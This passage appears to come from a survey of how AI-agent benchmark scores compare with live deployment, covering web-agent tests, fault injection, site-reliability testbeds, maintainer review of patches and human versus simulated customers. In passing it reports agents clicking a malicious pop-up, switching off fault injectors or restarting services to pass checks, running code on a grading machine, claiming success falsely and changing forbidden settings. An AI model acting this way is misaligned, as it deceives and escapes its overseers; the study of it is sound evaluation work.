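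Two tests on live websites can disagree as much as a simulation and a live test. WebVoyager, an older benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 real websites, and OpenAI reported that its Operator agent scored 87% on it. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) rewrote the benchmark in *Emergence WebVoyager* and measured 68.6% for the same agent. They required the agent to use the named website, whereas the original let it fall back on a search engine. They also removed questions that a model could answer from memory, which they estimated at about 15% of the original tasks, and had people grade the results. Operator completed every task on Apple's website but 35% of those on Booking.com, so the Booking.com figure is a better starting point than either average for a company that wants an agent to book hotels.

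*WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent Browser Use has a self-reported score of about 90% on WebVoyager but reached only 30% on Online-Mind2Web, which covers 136 websites and relies on careful human grading. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues describe ClawBench, another test on live sites, as part of a trend in which later studies find agents completing far fewer tasks than earlier results suggested. In these comparisons, the tasks became harder, the grading stricter and the websites more varied, all at the same time.

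### Injecting one failure at a time

To learn what a single difference does, researchers have to change it and keep the rest fixed. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, did this for website failures by placing a proxy, a program that relays traffic, between the agent and the site:

1. The agent requests a page, and the proxy receives the request.
2. The proxy passes on the site's reply unchanged, or delays it, or replaces it with an error.
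3. The agent sees the result and chooses its next action.

The website itself stays as it was, so a person in the agent's place could usually reload the page and carry on. A simulated network error meant a ten-second delay followed by an error page. A server error meant the standard code 500, which tells a browser that something went wrong at the other end. Kara and colleagues ran GPT-4o agents on WebArena, on WebVoyager and on REAL, a set of 112 tasks on replicas of well-known sites:

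| Benchmark | No fault | Server error | Network error | Network error, with advice to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 7.1% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 7.1% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 30.0% | 2.0% | 41.0% |

On WebArena, the agents mostly gave up when there was a network error. They took about three steps per task, compared with almost 13 without the error, and reported that the task was impossible. The harness explains part of the differences between rows. For example, WebVoyager's agent turns to Google when a site doesn't respond, which helps when one server is down but not when the whole connection is down.

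The last column shows the results after adding a short instruction to reload the page after a temporary error. The instruction restored nearly all of the lost performance on WebVoyager and less than half on WebArena, but made no useful difference on REAL. A low score under faults may therefore reflect a missing sentence in the agent's instructions, which is easy to check.

These figures measure how an error affects a run, not how often errors happen. If only one run in twenty hit a network error, the 12.4% success rate on WebArena would fall only to about 12%. The agents were weak by current standards, and newer models may well recover better. But Froger and colleagues tested stronger models on Gaia2 with added noise and also found large losses once tools failed often enough.

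*WAREX* also tested what happens when someone maliciously changes the state. A pop-up offered free bitcoin for clicking a button that led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of REAL's 112 tasks. It sometimes then continued its task on the unrelated site, and in one case an agent searched for a laptop there.

### Websites change and tests don't

The problems described so far make benchmark scores look too high, but scores can also be too low when a benchmark depends on real websites. An audit by Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld had stopped working because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points. That loss must apply only to the browser tasks, since 13 is 28% of 46. If a travel site renames the part of the page that holds the departure date, for example, a grading script looking for the old name finds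 nothing and fails an agent that chose the right day.

Tasks also expire. More than 75 of WebVoyager's tasks contained fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024, and became impossible once those dates passed. Research groups then moved the dates by different amounts. Akkil and colleagues point out that this changes the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month. Yuan and colleagues report that nearly half of the original tasks in Mind2Web, an early collection, went out of date within two years.

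An old score on a live-site benchmark is therefore hard to compare with a new one. Akkil and colleagues found that a site's content also varies with the visitor's location. The sports site ESPN shows the National Hockey League in some places and hides it in others, and European visitors meet cookie notices that Americans may not. Testers in Paris and Chicago who run the same agent on the same day can give it different tasks without knowing.

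Redesigns affect agents as well as graders. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions modelled on different periods of web design. One version puts the search box at the bottom of the page, and another adds pop-up advertisements. The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every version, so a change in score comes from the design. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to these changes. Agents that read the page's text became brittle after training on a single version.

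The small model Qwen-3 4B rose from 20.4% to 37.7% with a new method that included examples from several versions. Some of that gain came from richer training examples, which also recorded the teaching agent's plans and notes. The finding about single versions is more useful to someone who has tuned an agent to their company's own website, because it means the agent will need a new test after the next redesign.

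### Testbeds on running services

Benchmarks in site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running, are among the closest to the last column of the table. The agent works on a real, running application instead of a database or a folder of code. Most of these testbeds use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of machines and restarts programs that stop. The state includes the programs, their settings, stored data, queued work and the condition of the machines. A traffic generator simulates customer requests. The benchmark then introduces a fault that the agent has to repair.

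These benchmarks have to decide when a fault is fixed, and their rules have become stricter. Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, compare the earlier rules before setting out their own:

| Testbed | What is running | A repair passes if |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (2025) | Demonstration applications | Every service is up afterwards |
| ITBench (2025) | Kubernetes applications | The alert clears |
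| SREGym (May 2026) | Demonstration applications, with optional unrelated disturbances | The fault is gone and the system is healthy |
| Incident-Arena (October 2026) | A chat service, an online shop and business-management software | The service works under continuing traffic, the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the trigger, and nothing else is damaged |

Under ITBench's rule, an agent can succeed by restarting the program, because a restart can clear the alert even though many faults later come back. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop restarting programs could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, an agent could also find the program that injects the fault and switch it off, which isn't possible in a live system. SREGym hides its injection tools and checks the system itself, including the share of user requests that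 succeed.

*ITBench* (Jha, 2025) reported that agents resolved 11.4% of its site-reliability scenarios. A year later, Clark and colleagues ran 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, and the specialist agent Stratus, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, repaired 83.3% of them. The problems, agents and checks had all changed, so the rise can't be credited to better agents alone, but the older kind of problem is clearly no longer hard. Stratus repaired 59.0% of 13 problems built around new kinds of failure, such as faulty hardware and overloads that sustain themselves. It both diagnosed and repaired only 17.9% of these, compared with 63.7% of the older problems.

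SREGym can also add noise, meaning short disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and go away by themselves. Two patterns of noise started every five minutes and lasted two minutes each. The noise lowered the rate of correct diagnoses for every agent tested, by about ten percentage points for the three strongest. Its effect on repairs was less consistent. Stratus's repair rate fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. Agents tended to assume that the first anomaly they saw was the cause. Some found evidence of the real fault but disregarded it because it didn't fit the disturbance they were investigating.

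A benchmark described as using live systems may instead use recorded evidence. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a later offshoot of ITBench, describes its agents as diagnosing live systems, but Fu and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that use recorded evidence. Recordings are fine for testing diagnosis, but the agent can't try a repair and see whether it works.

### Repairs that don't last

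Incident-Arena's rule is the strictest because grading continues after the agent stops. Traffic runs for three more minutes while a program measures errors, delays and completed requests against limits based on a healthy system. The grader also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair holds. It checks that the agent left protected data alone and changed only what the task allowed.

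The best of ten combinations of model and harness, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex, passed 64.3% of its attempts at its best setting. There are only 20 tasks, and 13 of them use the same chat service, so the ranking of the top models is uncertain. The failures are more informative. Fu and colleagues count 1,948 of them, and a run could fail in several ways:

- In 782 failures, the repair was in place when the agent finished but didn't survive a restart or the next trigger.
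- In 756, the agent announced success while the service was still outside its limits.
- In 448, the agent changed a setting it had no permission to change.

Agents carried out every step of the reference repair in 1,638 runs, but only 59% of these passed. In about half of the rest, the agent made the right repair but stopped before the service recovered, for example while a backlog of requests remained. In nearly all the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing a setting it had already corrected. A grader that only compared settings at the right moment would have passed many of these failed runs. For eight models with comparable settings, raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the pass rate only from 39.2% to 43.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

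Incident-Arena still gives the agent one incident at a time and tells it that something is wrong. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes both aids. It injects about sixty faults in an hour, with roughly six active at once, and calls the agent every two minutes. The agent gets a growing list of alerts and has to work out what has gone wrong, using tools for reading logs, measurements and code. In the three applications, between 39% and 76% of the alerts could have belonged to more than one fault.

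For each fault, a program records whether the agent linked the right alerts to it (a), named the right cause (b) and repaired it (c), each as 0 or 1. Unless the agent attempts a forbidden operation, which none did, the score is

100 × average of (a + ab + abc) / 3

The best of ten methods scored 41.3. It earned 25.8 of those points by linking alerts correctly for 77.5% of the faults, and nearly all the rest by naming their causes. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time, and the one that reached 2.4% was a fixed set of rules with no language model.

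These results probably understate what a good agent could do. The researchers limited spending to less than $8 per run, used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna rather than the strongest models, and deliberately made the fault load heavier than in a normal hour. The benchmark also withdraws each fault after four to twelve minutes, so a slower repair gets no credit. In one run, Claude Code tried two useless settings changes and a rejected patch before it reached the correct rollback, two minutes before the benchmark withdrew the fault. A real fault would have remained, so the late repair would still have been useful. Under a lighter load of five faults, one simple agent handled 16.7% from start to finish, compared with none in the full test, though those shorter runs also differed in other ways.

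### What production adds

Even the strictest testbed leaves out most of the procedures and people around a live service. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes what should happen when a service slows down after a routine release. The agent looks up recent changes and who is responsible for them, runs a few targeted queries and proposes a remedy. The remedy has to pass checks against company policy. It then goes to a small share of the traffic first, and an automatic rule reverses it if errors rise. Some changes also need a person's approval.

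These controls can make a live agent do better or worse than its benchmark score suggests. They catch some mistakes that would fail a benchmark run, so the agent may do less damage. They also take time, and a repair that would have worked at once may wait twenty minutes for approval while the queue grows. Anyone comparing the two environments should record which controls apply to the live agent and which of its past failures they would have stopped. In their survey, Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose, and much less for agents that change settings themselves.

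A traffic generator sends requests that somebody designed, while real customers abandon baskets, press the button twice and arrive all at once when a sale begins. Faults can also return weeks after a repair, as well as minutes after it. Incident-Arena restarts a service once, but a company finds out at the end of the month whether the repair also holds when the monthly accounts are run.

Little evidence exists on how well people do on the same tests, so it is hard to say whether an agent's score is poor. Fu and colleagues cite one comparison, from the database benchmark DBA-Bench, in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

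### The case for a sealed test

Simulated tests also have advantages over live ones. Miyai and colleagues chose simulated sites because their tasks require an agent to collect large amounts of information, and on a real shop the products and review counts would change before anyone could check the answer. A simulated test gives every agent the same shop and lets agents make mistakes that would be unacceptable on a live system, such as cancelling orders or taking a payment system offline.

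In a test environment, the tester can also find out what would have happened without the agent. Tian and colleagues reran the same faults with nobody intervening and compared the harm to users, measured as the number of failed or very slow requests. With the best agent, the harm was 77.4% of the harm without intervention. With the worst, it was 150.5%, so users would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. A live service can't provide this comparison because its operators can't replay the same period without the agent.

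The clearest evidence about live conditions comes from sealed tests with one such condition added. *WAREX* adds a broken connection and *TimeWarp* adds a redesign, and both keep the tasks the same. Yuan and colleagues similarly use automatically generated websites with cookie notices, pop-ups and delays, and give every agent the same pages. The 70 chores on real sites are more lifelike, but their scores mix the effect of the websites with that of the tasks. A company can keep the benchmark, add the differences from its own table one by one, and see which of them lower the score. This won't cover differences that nobody thought to add, so a small trial on the real system is still necessary.

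### Checking where the test ends

A test environment has these advantages only if it is actually sealed. Fu and colleagues give their agent no direct internet access, and a proxy allows traffic only to the model and to sites that supply software packages. Even so, in an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine.

A gap that gives the agent access to systems outside the test could do more harm. Suppose a configuration error connects a security test to the internet, while the agent's instructions still describe a simulation. The agent might break into another company's system or upload a malicious package to a public software repository, treating either action as part of the exercise.

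The answer in the last row of the table therefore needs its own test. Before a run, a tester can try to reach an outside address, the grader and the company's real accounts from where the agent runs, with the agent's permissions. During the run, a separate program should record all outgoing traffic. If the boundary is open, the answers in other rows are wrong as well. For example, a fresh copy of the environment restores everything inside it but doesn't remove a malicious package from a public repository or from the computers of people who already installed it.

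## Comparing the grader with the people who accept the work

In a sealed test, a program still grades the work, but in a live system people decide whether to accept it. Maintainers merge a patch or send it back, and customers leave satisfied or call again the next day. Two studies from 2026 each kept the tasks of a well-known benchmark but replaced one part of the test with people. The first replaced the grader of SWE-bench Verified with maintainers, and the second replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with real people.

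### Four maintainers review 296 patches

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. These projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

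The comparison had four steps:

1. METR took the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and uploaded each to a private copy of the project, as it stood when the issue was open.
2. A maintainer reviewed the patch on GitHub like any other pull request and either accepted it or requested changes, with a reason. The maintainer also estimated how far the patch had come towards one that could be merged.
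3. The maintainers reviewed 47 gold patches in the same way, without being told which patches came from people.
4. METR counted every agent patch that had failed the tests as one the maintainers would not merge.

The fourth step would be unfair to the agents if the tests had rejected many good patches. To check, the maintainers also looked at 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid one for only one issue. This may not conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found unfair tests in many of the tasks that models fail. OpenAI asked whether a test would reject some valid solution, whereas the maintainers judged the patches that agents had actually written, and many of those may have been wrong anyway. The 31 patches also weren't a random sample.

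The concealment in the third step was imperfect, because maintainers might recognise a gold patch from their own project, and agents' code often has a recognisable style. The design is still stronger than that of METR's *Research Update* (2025), for which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 harder tasks.

### Why 34% becomes 50%

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, or about 32 of 47, even though their projects had merged all of them. Reviewers who turn away a third of the work their own projects once accepted will presumably turn away some good agent patches too. METR therefore divides:

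adjusted rate = raw acceptance rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, the adjusted rate is 50%. The test pass rate needs no adjustment because every gold patch passes the tests.

On average, the adjusted rate was 24.2 percentage points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together the two gaps imply these averages over the five models:

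| Measure | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| The patch passes the tests | about 58% |
| A maintainer accepts it | about 23% |
| The same, divided by 0.68 | about 33% |

The maintainers accepted about two in five of the patches that had passed. The adjustment raises this to nearly three in five. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches even after the adjustment, which is slightly more than these averages imply.

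The divisor is uncertain because it is estimated from 47 gold patches, giving a standard error of about 7 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. If the true rate were 61%, a raw 34% would become 56%, and if the true rate were 75%, it would become 45%. Neither correction would eliminate a gap of 24 points.

Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers err only by rejecting good patches. Suppose they accept 68% of good patches and, through oversight, 10% of bad ones. If they accept 34 out of 100 patches, the number of good ones, g, follows from

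0.68g + 0.10(100 − g) = 34

which gives g ≈ 41 instead of 50. METR's adjustment may therefore be too kind to the agents.

### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds: the patch didn't resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of objections varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't resolve the issue. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would earlier have failed the tests passed and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially lower than that of Anthropic's models.

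The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style. This is consistent with the stricter tests by Yu and colleagues, which rejected about 20% of passing patches for their behaviour alone. Maintainers rejected a larger share because they also judged how the code was written.

A human contributor can respond to a request for changes by revising the patch and submitting it again, but the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR also expects that better instructions would remove many of the quality problems. It therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. For a company, the gap mostly means extra review, because a patch that passes the tests may need another round or two before anyone can use it.

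The maintainers' fussiness over details explains only part of the gap. They rated about 85% of the gold patches at least 80% of the way to a mergeable state, so at least half of the gold patches they rejected were nearly ready. When METR repeated the analysis and counted any patch more than 80% of the way there as a success, the agents' scores were still only about half as high as under the tests.

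METR also expressed the gap in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, and about 8 minutes when it meant acceptance by the maintainers. Both figures depend on extrapolation because SWE-bench Verified has few very short or very long tasks, but extrapolation alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

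The study differed from ordinary code review in several ways. The maintainers had no continuous integration (automatic checks run on every proposed change), but METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests in the patches, which favoured the agents. Some of the issues were years old, and all the patches came from one harness. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so the study can't distinguish the project's standards from the reviewer's.

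### Is acceptable code improving more slowly?

Over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference could be chance, so it doesn't establish that agents are getting better at passing tests without getting much better at the job. When METR counted only the models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

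Five models are also too few to tell a slow, steady rise from a single jump. METR rightly treats the difference in trend as a weak finding, though the difference in level is well supported.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a direct repeat of the study with newer models. The nearest evidence comes from Cognition's FrontierCode. For its first version, more than 20 maintainers from 36 projects spent over 40 hours on each task and had to write down in advance what they would insist on in a review (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

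Working code can still fail a maintainer's criteria. In one task, the agent has to create a function that prints warnings to the error output, and use it for every warning in the program. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error output. A user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes the function to send warnings to a log file, the file will contain only the first line of each of these warnings. The maintainer had made this a blocking criterion, so the patch scored zero.

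Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies roughly 87% on the 50 easiest and 55% on the 50 in between. So whether a newer model writes mergeable code depends heavily on the choice of tasks. These scores can't extend METR's trend line, because the tasks are different, the scores include partial credit, and programs and language models graded the work. Cognition claims, based on its own analysis, that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks.

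*SWE-Gate* (2026) takes its standards from real reviews instead. The researchers found requirements that maintainers had raised in review comments and wrote separate tests for them. One example was keeping a change to the Python library Pydantic compatible with existing code. Many repairs that resolved the issue still violated such a requirement.

Experts objected less often when they judged only whether a repair closed the security hole, not whether they would merge it. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of 353 security repairs, experts judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. This count is a minimum because the experts saw a patch only when two automatic ratings of it differed by more than 20 points out of 100, so they never saw one that both ratings had wrongly approved.

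### People in place of the simulated customer

The second study kept the grader but replaced the simulated user with real people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon (2026) ran all 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people recruited online in the United States. Each person received the private instruction normally given to the simulated customer, then chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. Three people did each task, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

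They compared the users' messages on four kinds of behaviour. These are some of the differences:

| Behaviour | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 29.0% of messages have three words or fewer; 15.3% contain a polite phrase | GPT-4o: 1.0% and 49.0% |
| Information given | 2.6 identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
| Doubt and certainty | 7.3% of messages express doubt; 1.0% express certainty | GPT-4o: 14.6% express doubt; UserLM-8B: 3.0% and 10.6% |
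| Reaction to trouble | 8.4% of messages propose another approach | GPT-4o: 19.1%, with fewer accusations |

In one retail task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his details, the person playing him typed only a name and postcode. The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and later the customer couldn't say which order he meant, so the conversation took him eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, explained in full sentences that it had forgotten the order number, confirmed the return and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

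The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models as customers, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. The 63.6% has a standard error of about two points, so chance doesn't explain a 14-point gap, although 77.8% is the highest of many results. Four models trained to imitate users produced lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, so a simulated customer that lowers an agent's score isn't necessarily more realistic.

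They call the simulated customers an "easy mode". That is probably right, but some of the 14 points may come from the role-playing, because the human participants made some mistakes that real customers can't make. If a participant overlooks half of the instruction and asks for only one of two changes, the run fails even if the agent makes that change correctly. Real customers have no instruction to misread, though they may well misremember an order number.

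The researchers also used a language model to discard conversations in which the participant hadn't played the role or answered the survey with reasonable care. This was sensible, but a live service can't discard careless customers. The study's participants may therefore be more careful than real customers, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. The two distortions affect the measured gap in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the study which is stronger.

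### How useful is the index?

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It is the plain average of six numbers: one for each of the four kinds of behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match those with people, and one for how closely the model's survey answers match people's. For each behavioural measurement, the similarity between a model's value M and the human value H is

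2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100

For polite messages, GPT-4o's 49.0% and people's 15.3% give 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or about 48. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, has an index of 76.0. Comparing one group of people with another gives an index of 92.7.

The fifth number matters most to someone reading an agent's score. The researchers group tasks by difficulty, take the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users in each group, and average the differences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a low index, 60.3, but its average difference is only 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. GPT-5.1 has a higher index, 73.5, but a larger difference, 17.2 points. A model can sound unlike a customer and still lead to roughly the right score. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) similarly recommends checking success rates directly instead of assuming that they will be right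 if the simulator behaves naturally.

It is also hard to make a model realistic by instructing it. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed doubt roughly twice as often as people did. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points. This was a small trial of one prompt on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

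### A second study, with other people

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play customers on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with an agent running on GPT-4o. They chose three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, defined by how many of five runs with a simulated customer had succeeded, from none to all five. The simulated success rate on these tasks is therefore 50% by design. With the American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

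The overall difference is small, but the differences are larger when tasks are grouped by difficulty. On tasks where the agent had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make hard tasks look too hard and moderate ones too easy. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulation, because five runs are a small sample. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five runs about a third of the time, but it will still succeed with about 20% of later users.

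Their other findings don't depend on this sorting. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference of that size between two published scores may have nothing to do with the agents. Success also varied with how people speak. The rate was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the difference remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among those aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 people. For a shop whose customers resemble that group, the average would greatly overstate the agent's success.

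The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and decided who was at fault. The agent was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and the customer in 40.0%. In the conversations with people, the agent was at fault in 24.5% and the customer in 62.2%. Some of the customers' mistakes again come from role-playing, but real customers at a refund desk also misunderstand a question or answer only half of it. A company that studies failures only in simulation will focus on the agent's tool calls and do too little to help confused customers.

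Simulated users do better when they only have to answer the agent's questions. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark in which the agent can ask its user for help, reports that a manual review of 312 of the simulated user's replies found only four wrong, judged by whether a person with the same information would have replied similarly. Answering accurately is easier than behaving like a customer who may not know what the agent needs.

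### The reward and the customer's opinion

After each conversation, Zhou and colleagues asked the participant whether the agent had completed the task. The program also computed τ-bench's usual reward. The published percentages correspond to roughly these numbers of conversations:

| | The person called it a success | The person called it a failure or a partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 211 | 104 |
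| Reward 0 | 127 | 53 |

The program passed 64% of the conversations and people called 68% successful, but the two agreed on only 264 of the 495 conversations (53%), about as many as expected by chance at those rates. Some of the 104 conversations that the program passed but people called unsuccessful may be correct refusals, because the survey's options include "No" for a policy reason that the agent clearly explained. When the researchers treated such refusals as a separate category, the association between the program's results and people's answers was still weak, at 0.168 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). People's ratings of efficiency, smoothness and overall performance were also nearly the same whether the program passed or failed the conversation.

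This doesn't show that the reward is wrong in half of the conversations. The participants had no list of the correct changes, so they could be satisfied even if the agent refunded the wrong card. A participant who forgot part of the instruction would also be satisfied, because the agent had done everything they asked, even though the database then didn't match the target. In other cases the participant was right, because the agent had found a good outcome that the target didn't allow or because the task was one of τ-bench's faulty ones. The study doesn't count how often each happened.

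A language model would have been a poor substitute for the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as considerably more human-like than the participants did and gave much higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but it rated task completion slightly lower. Simulated users can also have biases that existing checks miss. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) altered a simulated user's feedback to favour one agent, which changed the agents' scores and ranks. None of four existing methods for checking simulated users detected the bias.

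### Correct, acceptable and satisfying

Both studies involve three different standards. Work is correct if it does what the task requires, acceptable if the person responsible for the system is willing to let it stand, and satisfying if the person who asked for it is content. For example, if a customer wants a refund for a kettle bought two years ago and the shop's policy doesn't allow one, a polite refusal is correct and acceptable to the manager, but the customer may still be annoyed.

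Any of the three can come without the others:

| Case | Correct | Acceptable | Satisfying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch that prints every warning properly but in a way that will break later | Yes | No | Probably, to the program's users |
| A merged speed improvement that makes nothing faster | No | Yes, until someone measures it | Until someone measures it |
| A justified refusal of a refund | Yes | Yes | Often not |
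| A message that the refund is on its way, when no refund exists | No | No | Until the customer checks her account |

Ratings also depend on when users are asked. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate websites for simulated users with different backgrounds, who rate the result from 1 to 5. On failed tasks that should have changed a website, the average rating was 3.55 when the agent reported back and 2.39 after the user had looked at the site. A survey at the end of a customer service chat collects the first kind of rating. A shop would learn more by asking a week later, when customers know whether their refund has arrived.

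Users' later ratings aren't always fairer, though. Some users had asked only for a draft, or wanted to review the form before anything was sent. When an agent rightly stopped there, 62% of these users considered the task done, but their average rating fell to 1.86 after they checked the site and found it unchanged. The researchers therefore treat the first rating as the measure of service and the second as a check against the original goal.

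*GAUGE* (2026) also warns against using satisfaction as a stand-in for success. It deliberately weakened an agent in 12 ways and compared satisfaction ratings of the conversations with a program's check of the outcome. Between 44% and 70% of the conversations were rated satisfactory but failed the check, depending on the simulated user and the measure of satisfaction. These rates would be lower for a good agent, but satisfaction is most likely to mislead a company when its agent is failing.

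### When the human judge is wrong

METR's maintainers rejected a third of the gold patches, but since only one person reviewed each patch, the study can't show how often two maintainers would have disagreed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an older experiment that gives some idea. Le and colleagues asked 35 professional developers whether 189 computer-generated patches were correct, with five developers judging each patch independently. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62.4%.

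A little inconsistency is enough to produce this much disagreement. If each developer independently had a 9% chance of departing from the usual verdict on any patch, all five would agree 0.91⁵ = 62% of the time, and a majority vote of three would be wrong only about 2% of the time. The disagreements are probably concentrated on difficult patches, where a second or third opinion helps less. Still, 9% is far below the 32% of gold patches that METR's maintainers rejected. Developers seem to agree fairly well on whether a patch works, but much less on whether it is good enough to merge.

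More reviewers don't help when they all overlook the same thing. Automatically generated tests later showed that reviewers had wrongly accepted several patches. Speed is especially hard to judge by reading code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow programs and timed 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Twenty-eight of the fixes came with tests, but in 17 cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't have shown the maintainers whether the fix worked.

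The same study shows why merge rate alone is a poor measure of quality. Maintainers merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of those by people. For pull requests that a reviewer had approved, however, the rates were almost equal, at 95% and 96%. Without an approval, 12% of the agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 61% of the human ones. Part of the human advantage probably comes from trusted developers whose projects let them merge work without a formal review. A company that compares its agent's merge rate with its employees' should first check whether both go through the same review process.

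Reversals after the merge provide a further check. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and recorded which ones developers reversed. Developers reversed those from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, and those from Devin about 1.3 times as often. GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code showed no clear difference from people. Merged agent code therefore seems to last about as well as human code, at least for three months. However, teams may give agents easier work, and developers don't reverse changes whose faults they haven't noticed, such as a speed improvement that does nothing.

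## Measuring success over repeated runs

An average score doesn't show whether an agent that handled a request correctly on Monday will do so again on Tuesday. The manager of the shop's refund desk needs to know this because the desk gets the same kinds of request every day.

Suppose two agents each succeed in 75% of their runs. The steady agent always solves the same three-quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the erratic agent has a 75% chance of solving any task on each run. Over 1,000 similar requests, each agent would get about 250 wrong. But a manager can find out which requests the steady agent fails and send those to a colleague, leaving the agent only requests it gets right. She can't do this with the erratic agent, because it may fail on any request.

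The erratic agent is the better choice if someone can check each result before it takes effect. Retrying each failed task once raises its success rate to 1 − 0.25² ≈ 94%, but the steady agent fails the same tasks again.

### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures tell these agents apart. Both come from running each task several times and averaging over the tasks:

- pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds.
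- pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed.

Researchers had long used pass@k for code generation when Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k with τ-bench. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, they estimate the two measures as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

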